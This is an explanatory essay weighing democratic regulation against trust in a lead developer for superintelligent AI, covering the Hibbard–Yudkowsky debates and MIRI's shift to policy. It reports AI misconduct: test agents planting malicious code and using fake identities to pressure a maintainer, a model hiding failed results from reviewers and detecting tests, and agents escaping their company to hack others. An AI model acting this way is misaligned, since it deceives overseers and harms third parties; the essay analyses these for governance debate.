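# Democratic Regulation or a Well-Intentioned Lead Developer: Which to Trust with Superintelligent AI

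## What are the two choices, and what dangers must they handle?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several companies are trying to build one, and people who take the prospect seriously disagree about who should decide how they do it. Some want elected governments to bind developers by law, because they believe democratic politics, despite its faults, has protected ordinary people better than any alternative. Others think governments are too slow or too ill-informed for the job, and hope a capable, well-intentioned project will build superintelligence first. The disagreement goes back at least to a 2003 mailing-list debate, when there was little to regulate.

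*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, cites Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition. It requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system about as able as the median person at most cognitive tasks. A program that is superhuman only at Go or at predicting protein shapes is neither AGI nor superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever they legally can,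 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, so in official American usage the phrase can now cover an ordinary chatbot. The argument about trust concerns superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies closest to superintelligent AI, and AI already does a good part of their research. Anthropic says AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI says that for every day one of its researchers works, the AI agents they direct (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year (ai-monitor, 2026, *#waskannschonpassieren*).

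Alignment can mean making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, or making it reliably pursue aims that are good for people. The difference matters here because a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned only in the first sense, and would be a disaster for people. Even the first kind of alignment, which is the easier one, is unsolved. Faisal quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 to the British prime minister from the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers want.

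### Two kinds of danger

Technical risk is the danger that an AI escapes human control or does harm that nobody intended. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports a small example from the Institute's routine security testing in the summer of 2026. Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. The testers had not sanctioned any of this. The worry is that a superintelligent AI could behave the same way and be too capable for anyone to catch.

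Political risk is the danger that a few people use a controllable AI to dominate everyone else. This danger would remain even if the alignment problem were completely solved. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of officers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse. Suppose a president commands a superintelligence that obeys every order. The president could hand surveillance, planning and weapons over to machines, and would no longer need those people to cooperate. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention plans for political takeovers among the possible uses of AGI, though their survey is mostly about systems that do harm despite their owners' good intentions.

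Concentrated power is not automatically catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who says it is should explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In the president's case, they fail because courts and legislatures need people to carry out their orders, and the president no longer depends on those people.

A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Competing developers hurry, which makes technical accidents more likely, so one might put all the work into a single secret project with no domestic rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers such a project under direct US government control and notes that it might buy up so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else could train an advanced model. That would remove much of the haste, but it would also leave one organisation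 with the most powerful technology anyone has made. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a system that gives a state an advantage over its foreign enemies also shifts the balance of power at home.

Spreading the technology among many developers makes it harder for any one of them to rule, but each independent developer is also another place where safety can fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. Someone must also ensure that nearly all the others are safe, or at least unable to do great damage.

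### The two choices

Democratic regulation means binding rules on AI development, made and enforced by governments that voters can replace. The government leaves building AI to companies, universities and others, and the law sets out what they must do first and what they may not do at all. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes two US proposals of this kind. Under one, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, the biggest companies would need an off switch for each of their most advanced models. The other, the Beyer-Jacobs bill, would have government-assigned testers check a model before the company releases it or uses it broadly in-house. Covering internal use is important because a developer close to superintelligence might use its best system for months without selling it to anyone.

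Government ownership is a different arrangement because the state is the developer, and whoever is supposed to restrain the project answers to the same government that runs it. A ban is also different because it permits no developer. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, also separated a ban from regulation when he listed the options as prohibiting AI, allowing it without regulation, and allowing it with regulation. In practice, these categories can overlap. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose to outlaw recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors with no human intervention. Their proposal forbids one method and leaves the rest of the field legal, so it counts as regulation, but a company that sees no other way to reach superintelligence would reasonably call it a ban.

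Trusting the lead developer means relying on the values and skill of whichever company or project is closest to superintelligence. The developer may hire auditors, publish test results and listen to critics, but no outside body can overrule it or make it stop.

By that standard, the main US federal response of 2026 is a form of trust. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company can carry on even if an outside evaluator objects. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) adds that it gives no public authority the power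 to receive reports or impose sanctions. The classic case for a lead developer is for trusting a particular project because of its good values, whereas the accord extends the same trust to all six signatories, whichever of them is ahead.

### What it means to trust either one

When deciding which candidate to trust, it helps to ask separately whether each one means well, whether it is competent, and whether anyone can correct it when it makes a mistake.

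Both AI developers and elected leaders have mixed motives. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for investors, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can sincerely care about those risks and still be influenced by the prospect of such a valuation. Among elected leaders, Trump has pressed for rapid development to outpace China.

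Competence is easier to observe. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 and that the company did not notice. This reflects badly on a developer that wants to be left alone, but also on the government whose websites they were. By Kornbluh's figures, the federal AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. Some weaknesses affect both sides equally and so give no reason to choose one over the other. Faisal reports that when the AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, the model hid failed results from reviewers and in 85 percent of runs suspected that it was being tested. A safety test is worth less when the model can recognise it, whether a company or the state runs the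 test.

The two choices differ by definition in who can correct the developer. Under regulation, an outside body can overrule it, and voters can replace the government behind that body. If the lead developer is trusted instead, only people inside the company can correct it. Anyone who prefers the developer therefore has to show either that its intentions or competence are better by enough to make up for the lack of outside correction, or that the power to overrule it would do more harm than good. That could happen if, for example, a regulator who understands the technology poorly forced a careful company into a worse decision. Outside correction helps only if it arrives in time and the regulator is either right more often than the developer or at least wrong about different things.

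### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff, often called "hard", would last days or months, and a slow or "soft" one would last years or decades. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of taste. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that Bugaj and Goertzel, who described the two scenarios, reserved "hard" for a period of months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extend it to a few years because society might fail to react properly even in that time.

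The main reason to expect rapid progress is a feedback loop. More capable AI can do more AI research, which produces more capable AI, as the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains. Sotala and Yampolskiy show why such a loop could look harmless until late. Suppose the machines' share of the work takes almost no time, so people are the bottleneck. A project that needs only half the original human work then runs twice as fast, which is manageable, but one that needs 1 percent runs a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the last human tasks disappear. By this arithmetic, a company whose AI had taken over 26 percent of the work would speed up by only about a third. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found a larger effect, with Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. The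 larger effect is plausible because AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

How far the loop will go is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra machines, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, spending 2.5 and algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. The effect on ability depends on how ability scales with computing. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before, ability rises by one equal step a year. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it multiplies tenfold a year. If AI research raises the growth rate, the curve becomes hyperbolic and in theory reaches infinity at a finite date, though in any real system shortages and physical limits would flatten it first. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these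 will happen, or when the flattening would start.

The difference matters enormously to a legislature. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh describes it, would give federal agencies six months to publish safety standards, and Congress would have to pass it first. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI also rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that this mismatch in speed between the technology and governments keeps her up at night. No parliament could hold hearings, draft a bill and pass it during a takeoff that lasted a few weeks.

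Regulation could still be useful in a fast takeoff. A law already in force, with an off switch and inspectors in place, would bind the developer during those weeks as much as before them. But the legislature would lose the chance to learn from its first attempt and amend it. The lead developer would lose much the same chance, because there would be little time to notice a mistake in the system's aims before it was too late to correct the system. Regulation would lose more, since the ability to correct mistakes is its chief advantage.

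A slow takeoff gives lawmakers time, and it weakens the case for relying on a well-intentioned lead developer. Over ten years, other developers catch up and many powerful systems exist at once, so the first developer's good values have much less influence on the outcome. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the fear that the systems least constrained by respect for human values would win such a competition. They also warn that a takeoff can be slow for a decade and then turn fast, so a government that waits to see whether the takeoff is slow or fast may find out too late to legislate.

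### Who leans which way

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is the most prominent head of government on the side of public control. He says in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", though internationally he has proposed only four principles for the G20 to agree on, not a law. Kornbluh wants binding American law, and Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also rejects leaving the matter to the companies. Trump leans the other way, and his government, which is also elected, chose self-regulation. He told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, and said of the companies after the accord, "They're going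 to police themselves." His adviser David Sacks treated the accord as finishing the job. The company heads who signed or praised it are harder to place, though none of them asked the public to trust one company alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading its own.

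## How did the argument for democratic regulation begin?

The 2003 debate started from a few pages about public policy near the end of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical document on how to design an AI that benefits people and keeps doing so after improving itself far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Section 4.2.1 of the web edition is about regulation, which he opposed.

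Yudkowsky's main reason was that able researchers already provided some protection. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest people, who were the most likely to work out how to make an AI safe. Congress or a committee would enforce whichever guidelines it found most plausible. He thought those guidelines would be bad, because people picture an AI as a resentful captive and ask for unbreakable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In his view, rules come too late once an AI has stopped wanting to help people, so researchers have to work on what it wants.

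Yudkowsky thought even a correct theory would be hard to turn into law. He compared the task to legally requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in separate, well-organised parts. A court can force a programmer who doesn't understand modularity to write code that looks modular, but the code probably won't actually be modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI and also let a court check compliance. He therefore expected whatever Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", and preferred informal pressure from people free to judge each project for themselves.

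He conceded that a review board could be useful even if it knew less than the average researcher, as long as it knew more than the worst of the leading projects and did enough good there to outweigh the trouble it caused elsewhere. This is a fair test, and it makes the case against regulation depend on how bad the worst leading project is.

In the same document, Yudkowsky also expected growing computing power to let less and less talented people build AI, without making it easier to build a safe one. If funding came to matter more than talent, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of how to make AI safe.

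### Hibbard's critique

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to AGI and SL4, two mailing lists on advanced AI. Hibbard (2003) thought money would matter most, and called the neglect of politics by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) a fundamental error.

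He agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would want to serve everybody. But wealthy organisations would get those ideas by reading published papers, hiring the researchers, buying their work or, in a government's case, seizing it. The strongest AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Whoever owned those computers would decide what the AIs valued, so the researchers' good intentions would hardly matter. A corporation would want profits, and a government would want political and military power.

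Hibbard proposed a broad public movement to push elected governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development and enforce the rules. He wrote that the public has generally protected itself from the rich and powerful this way, and compared the rules he wanted to those on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

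### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the next day, in a message that Hibbard keeps on his website. Hibbard had warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky extended the warning to the good intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident.

He also denied that there was any conflict of interest to settle: "There is nothing to fight over." American women could not vote in 1900, and later generations will probably find today's morals barbaric too. So nobody should freeze their own values into a superintelligence, whether a dictator, a company or a democratic majority. The right design would represent the whole species and be able to improve morally, as people can, so builders who committed to that standard would have nothing to quarrel about.

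Yudkowsky also addressed the possibility that they wouldn't commit to it. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI any set of values also knows how to give it fair ones, because getting an AI to hold the values you intended is very hard and choosing fair values is comparatively easy. Would-be dictators who lacked this knowledge would kill themselves along with everyone else, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had the knowledge would use it for something "so small and mean".

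Yudkowsky's claim about difficulty has held up, but his claim about character had little support even when he made it. Skill at a hard science does not make people decent. Very able physicists built nuclear weapons for Stalin, for example. Yudkowsky also treated alignment as a single achievement, but a dictator needs only the easier kind, which is making an AI obey its makers.

He then listed six assumptions that he said Hibbard's politics rested on, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

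| What Yudkowsky said Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply |
| --- | --- |
| 1. AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding the long-term effects of what one does. |
| 2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing behind it, and everyone has much the same kind of AI. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms. Nobody will be able to keep the essential algorithms secret from powerful organisations. |
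| 3. No AI rapidly improves itself, and there is no "first" AI. Everyone's AI gets better at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how young AIs should be trained and how AI will evolve. |
| 4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building a safe AI is easy. |
| 5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public expects government workers to do this for nuclear energy. It won't be simple for AI, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
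| 6. Society and the developer want different things from the AI, officials can understand the difference, and settling it matters more than the developer's greater competence. | Some organisations will have motives to build AIs for profit or military victory. Such AIs may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, or kill a lot of people. |

The list is more useful as a set of facts about AI that would make regulation easier than as a description of what Hibbard believed, because he disowned several of the items.

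### How the six assumptions look in 2026

AIs are no longer just tools. Nobody had asked the agents in the AI Security Institute's tests to slip malicious code into an open-source project, but they tried to. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name came out, describes OpenAI agents that broke loose inside the company in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. (So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky.) Yudkowsky was right on this point, although AIs are still tools most of the time, and their owners can still use them against other people.

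Hibbard was right about computing. The companies closest to superintelligence are very rich, and no lone genius with a desktop computer has overtaken them. He was less accurate about secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason would make no sense if the other developers already had the information. Still, several powerful organisations know enough to stay near the front, which is all Hibbard's argument requires.

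Hibbard's view of takeoff is harder to judge. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought the two sides differed mainly over takeoff speed. On 26 May Hibbard predicted that real machine intelligence was decades away and that the singularity, by which he meant a very rapid rise to very high intelligence, would come years or decades after that. He reasoned that a machine cannot think intelligently about horses until it has connected the word to how they look, sound and smell, and that wisdom takes long experience. That reasoning has held up badly, because language models have since become very capable by learning from text. His dates have held up better, since AI has entered society gradually, through several competing companies, with no sudden leap by a single project.

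That could change soon. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. So although Hibbard described the first two decades more accurately, Yudkowsky may still prove right about the end.

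In 2003, Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that alignment is not easy, but they differed on how hard it is. Hibbard drafted a regulation that would make human happiness the only initial value of any powerful learning machine, which would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could satisfy such a value with a euphoric drug, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He argued that the design would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would know that happiness means family, freedom and meaningful work. As an example, he said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

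His reply shows that a clever AI would understand what people mean by happiness, but not that it would want them to be happy. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably understood that reviewers wanted to see its failed results, and it hid them anyway. Yudkowsky also warned in 2003 that people with enough computing power might build AI by brute force without understanding it, and that nobody could make an AI safe that way. The companies today are uncomfortably close to that position, since according to the AI Security Institute they have no method for ensuring that their models do what the companies want.

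Nobody, including the developers, can tell whether a design is safe just by looking at it. Under the regulation Hibbard had in mind, designers would have to satisfy regulators that their system was safe. Outside reviewers can already do some useful checking of that sort. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A regulator could act on a finding like that without being able to inspect a model's values directly. However, METR is a private group, and it worked with the access Anthropic chose to give it.

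The conflict of interest that Yudkowsky denied is real. Companies decide whom their models obey and what the models refuse to do, and a company worth a trillion dollars, or a president who wants to stay in office, may decide differently from the public. The hardest judgement on the list is whether this matters more than the developer's greater competence. Yudkowsky's answer made sense if the best researchers knew how to avoid the accident and officials did not. When nobody knows how, developers still understand their own systems better than officials do, but they have less of an advantage in avoiding the accident than he supposed.

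### Hibbard's argument as premises

Hibbard never set his case out formally. Put together from the critique and the messages that followed, it runs like this:

1. Powerful organisations will build superintelligence.
2. Nobody can rely on those organisations' good intentions.
3. Democratic government has a better record than any alternative of protecting the general interest against powerful people.
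4. That record carries over to superintelligence.
5. Governments can write workable rules and enforce them in time, without handing the lead to someone worse.

Therefore governments should regulate the development of superintelligence, because the alternatives are worse.

Hibbard concluded only that regulation was "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives", and wrote that he had "never claimed that AI safety is a sure thing". He thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, because frightened voters would demand action, and almost certainly unsafe.

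Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered that his argument rested on the danger of unregulated AI, not on confidence that he knew how to regulate it. He offered his draft rule anyway and said that professionals would have to refine it.

Regulation is worth having if disaster is less likely with it than without it. Hibbard put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0. If that is right, a scheme that fails nineteen times out of twenty is still an improvement, and he hardly needs to show that his rules would work. This makes his argument easier to defend than it looks, but it also makes it depend heavily on that estimate. If the chance is really 30 percent, a clumsy law that distracted careful developers and raised it to 40 percent would be worse than no law, and he would have to show in detail that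 his own law would do better.

He gave no calculation for the figure. He seems to have counted an AI as unsafe if it ran out of control or if it served its owners at everyone else's expense, which helps explain why the figure is so high.

Hibbard also supported some premises better than others. He had good reasons for the first two. Large computers cost money, and as he pointed out, even generally well-meaning institutions may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives. He relied on familiar examples such as consumer protection for the democratic record, and he mostly assumed that this record would extend to superintelligence.

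He dealt only briefly with enforcement against outlaw projects and unregulated countries, and he also assumed there would be a lot of time. He expected no political drive for regulation until machines showed real intelligence, and he thought regulating sooner would do harm. If takeoff were too fast for the public to react, he thought there would be no point worrying about regulation, because it would be too late. Jurkovic's advice in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) is very different because he expects superintelligence around early 2028. He considers lobbying California and persuading the companies to slow down without government involvement among the most promising options. He would turn to Congress or the White House only if a much worse incident pushed them to act.

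### Yudkowsky's counter-argument as premises

Yudkowsky's side, taken from Yudkowsky's policy pages and the 2003 messages, comes out as follows:

1. People are far more likely to destroy the world with AI by accident than to take it over on purpose.
2. Avoiding the accident requires a deep understanding of alignment, which nobody can yet turn into rules for others to follow.
3. Anyone who has that understanding can give an AI fair values, and will want to.
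4. Legislators lack the understanding and do not realise it, so they would enforce rules that sound good and fail.
5. The most advanced projects will have the ablest researchers, who are the likeliest to have the understanding.
6. The first AI to improve itself rapidly will settle the outcome, so there will be no later chance to correct it.

Therefore it is safer to rely on the ablest careful project, and to help it, than to regulate.

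Yudkowsky was also comparing two options. He said he would rather trust the process that puts the best researchers in front than "a committee of 'elderly but distinguished scientists'", but he did not say that those researchers would succeed.

The premise about able researchers is the weakest. A company can hire people who are very skilled at making AI powerful but have little skill at making it safe. Yudkowsky himself says that cheap computing would also let money substitute for talent.

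The last premise explains why he worried so little about enforcement. In 2001 he thought a successful Friendly AI would probably become a kind of operating system for the solar system, doing the policing itself and leaving people alone unless they tried to harm each other. He insisted that the AI would decide whether to take on this role, and that its programmers would get no special say. But the programmers would still have decided to switch it on without asking anyone. He had argued against regulation on the grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process, a good principle that applies to an AI project at least as well as to a committee.

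At the end of May the two men nearly stated the question of trust outright. Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and replied that everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. Neither of Yudkowsky's points settles much, because Hibbard had never called democracy infallible, and ignorance in Congress counts against it only if whoever would otherwise be in charge knows enough to do better.

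### Later exchanges, 2005 to 2013

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Collective Volition, a design in which an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want and act on that. He advised against fighting over the AI's initial design. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that this advice left only one path to safe AI, which was for the Singularity Institute (SIAI) to build it first. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. Even if it did, he thought the US government would take over the project, much as it had suppressed cryptography research in the 1970s.

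Hibbard found another gap in the plan. If the AI found no collective wish that humanity shared, it would decline to create a superintelligence, but nothing would stop other people from building one by another method. If the institute then turned to politics to stop them, he expected it to lose, because voters would be getting such large benefits from smarter machines.

In May 2006, Hibbard put the problem to Yudkowsky in a question submitted to the Singularity Summit at Stanford. *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006) asked whether Yudkowsky's institute meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, Hibbard asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? It is a good question, because a design that only careful people adopt gives no protection against careless ones. In another message that day, *the Singularity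 Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulation.

The distinction between technical and political risk comes from a 2012 dialogue between Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Hibbard worried more about an AI that understood what its rich and powerful masters wanted and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that exterminated everyone because it had failed to learn human values. He thought AI experts who reassured the public were overlooking this danger because they considered only the risk of AI escaping control, which they did not take seriously.

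Muehlhauser agreed that the political problem was very hard and would not say whether the technical problem was harder, but he pressed Hibbard on the technical one. He said that an AI able to destroy humanity would be able to learn human values, but that learning them would not motivate it to serve them. He argued that a great many possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe people out, and he compared getting the right goal on the first try to making the very first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

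In his defence, Hibbard argued that every reasonable person ranks human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's values would rule it out. Muehlhauser replied that some people think there are fates worse than extinction, and that a few philosophers would welcome a painless end to all suffering. More seriously, someone would still have to define "human" and "extinction" for a machine that takes its instructions literally and has enormous power to carry them out.

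Muehlhauser had the stronger argument here, because Hibbard's answer starts from an AI that already has humanity's combined values as its goal, and installing that goal is the difficult part. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. But he also made a point that did not depend on intuition. The institute wanted the world to speed up safety research and slow down research into more capable AI, and Hibbard told Muehlhauser that doing this globally would take an intense political effort. He thought the slowdown was impossible anyway because so many businesses and armies wanted the technology. Muehlhauser thought it was merely very difficult, and suggested getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction.

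In 2013 the institute still planned to rely on research. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of a meeting that year where critics questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about their plans. One of the critics was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

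The project did not have to be in MIRI's basement, Yudkowsky added, but it had to care far more about safety than any existing AI project did. He saw little hope in handing safety results to some random project that was about to destroy the world. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a massive jumble of machine-learning methods, very different from what someone would build if they thought about safety from the start. These remarks amount to giving up the old premise about able researchers. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the leading projects to be the most likely to get safety right, but by 2013 he expected them to get it wrong unless he or someone like him was in charge.

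### The institute turns to governments

The research did not produce a solution. According to MIRI's account of its history, Soares wrote in December 2020 that its latest big research effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy to prioritize policy and public communication. Its first objective is now an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand the technology far better and can keep it from malicious or careless people. If governments won't agree to that, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut dangerous projects down later.

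MIRI's reasons were that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that it had found politicians and the public more sensible than it expected. Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the majority leader opened by asking those present how likely they thought doomsday was, while senators took notes. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that Representative Brad Sherman, whose committee's hearing on such technologies had come up in the 2003 debate, held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress in January 2026.

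Some people thought the change was overdue. In *robo's Shortform*, an online comment, the pseudonymous writer robo (2024) mocked the AI safety community for spending 2013 to 2023 researching how to build AI when the question was how to stop people building dangerous AI. In robo's account, the community had thought it gauche to ask governments to make that illegal. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the institute's announcement, Lisa Thiergart said that she expected more in the next few years from influencing decision-makers inside the companies than from regulation.

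In reversing its position, MIRI conceded a good deal to Hibbard. It now agrees that able and well-meaning researchers will not be enough, and that somebody must be able to compel the companies. It looks to governments for that power, which is the answer Hibbard was trying to elicit in 2006. It has also adopted the form of his argument. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seem "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

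MIRI still thinks accident is the main danger, so its new policy doesn't concede that Hibbard was right about AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction, whoever builds it. MIRI reached its new policy by keeping most of Yudkowsky's old premises and dropping the one about able researchers. If an accident would be fatal and nobody understands how to avoid it, no project is able enough to rely on, and the only course left is to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

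That is a ban, which Hibbard opposed. He wanted people to have the benefits of AI under public supervision. MIRI doubts that supervision can work, and warned in 2024 that even after a halt, regulators might have trouble telling when it was safe to start again. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2001, that no court could check whether an AI was safe. A ban would be easier for officials to carry out than supervision, since they would only have to find large training runs and stop them, but voters would have to give up the benefits that Hibbard expected them to insist on.

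MIRI has not become keener on governments building superintelligence themselves. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) summarises Rob Bensinger's argument that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt its development rather than race to build it.

The new strategy also doesn't depend on Hibbard's claim about democracy. MIRI hopes to persuade what Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, calls the "major powers". These would have to include China, whose people cannot vote their government out. MIRI appeals to states because they can enforce a halt, whereas Hibbard wanted elected governments to regulate AI because the public could control them. He also thought people should have a say in a change that would remake their lives, even if somebody else could manage it for them. He made that part of the case in his message of 29 May 2003, under the heading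 "The consent of the governed".

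## How well have democracies protected their citizens' general interests?

Hibbard's argument holds only if elected governments have protected ordinary people from the powerful better than any alternative has. He offered little evidence for this, but economists and political scientists have tested it with data from most of the world's countries. On the whole he was right about dangers that voters can see, but much less so about dangers that are slow, invisible or yet to happen. This is a problem for anyone who wants democracy to deal with superintelligence.

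### Why elections might protect people

The classic explanation is in John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill argued that each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", even when rulers mean well. His example was the British working class, most of whom could not vote at the time. He believed that the governing classes sincerely wanted to help workers and gave up their own money to do it, but that Parliament hardly ever looked at a question the way a worker would. He doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any merit in the strikers' side of a dispute, although people who had studied the matter knew there was plenty.

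This part of the democratic case applies even to a well-intentioned developer. People at an AI company could want to benefit everyone and still overlook what a Nigerian farmer or a retired bus driver would mind losing. Yudkowsky's proposal, Collective Volition, would help with this if it worked, but people outside the project would have no way to object if it didn't.

Mill also made an exception for extreme emergencies, when he thought a free nation could accept a temporary dictator who used the power only to remove obstacles to freedom. Someone who thinks the arrival of superintelligence is such an emergency could cite him, but they would have to explain how the dictatorship would end, since Mill excused only a dictator who restores self-government.

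Democracies protect only people who can vote. Mill conceded that every free state up to his time had extended its privileges to only part of the community. Children, foreigners and people not yet born still can't vote. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American law on superintelligence would give no say to nearly everybody it affected, though a company's decision would give no say to Americans either.

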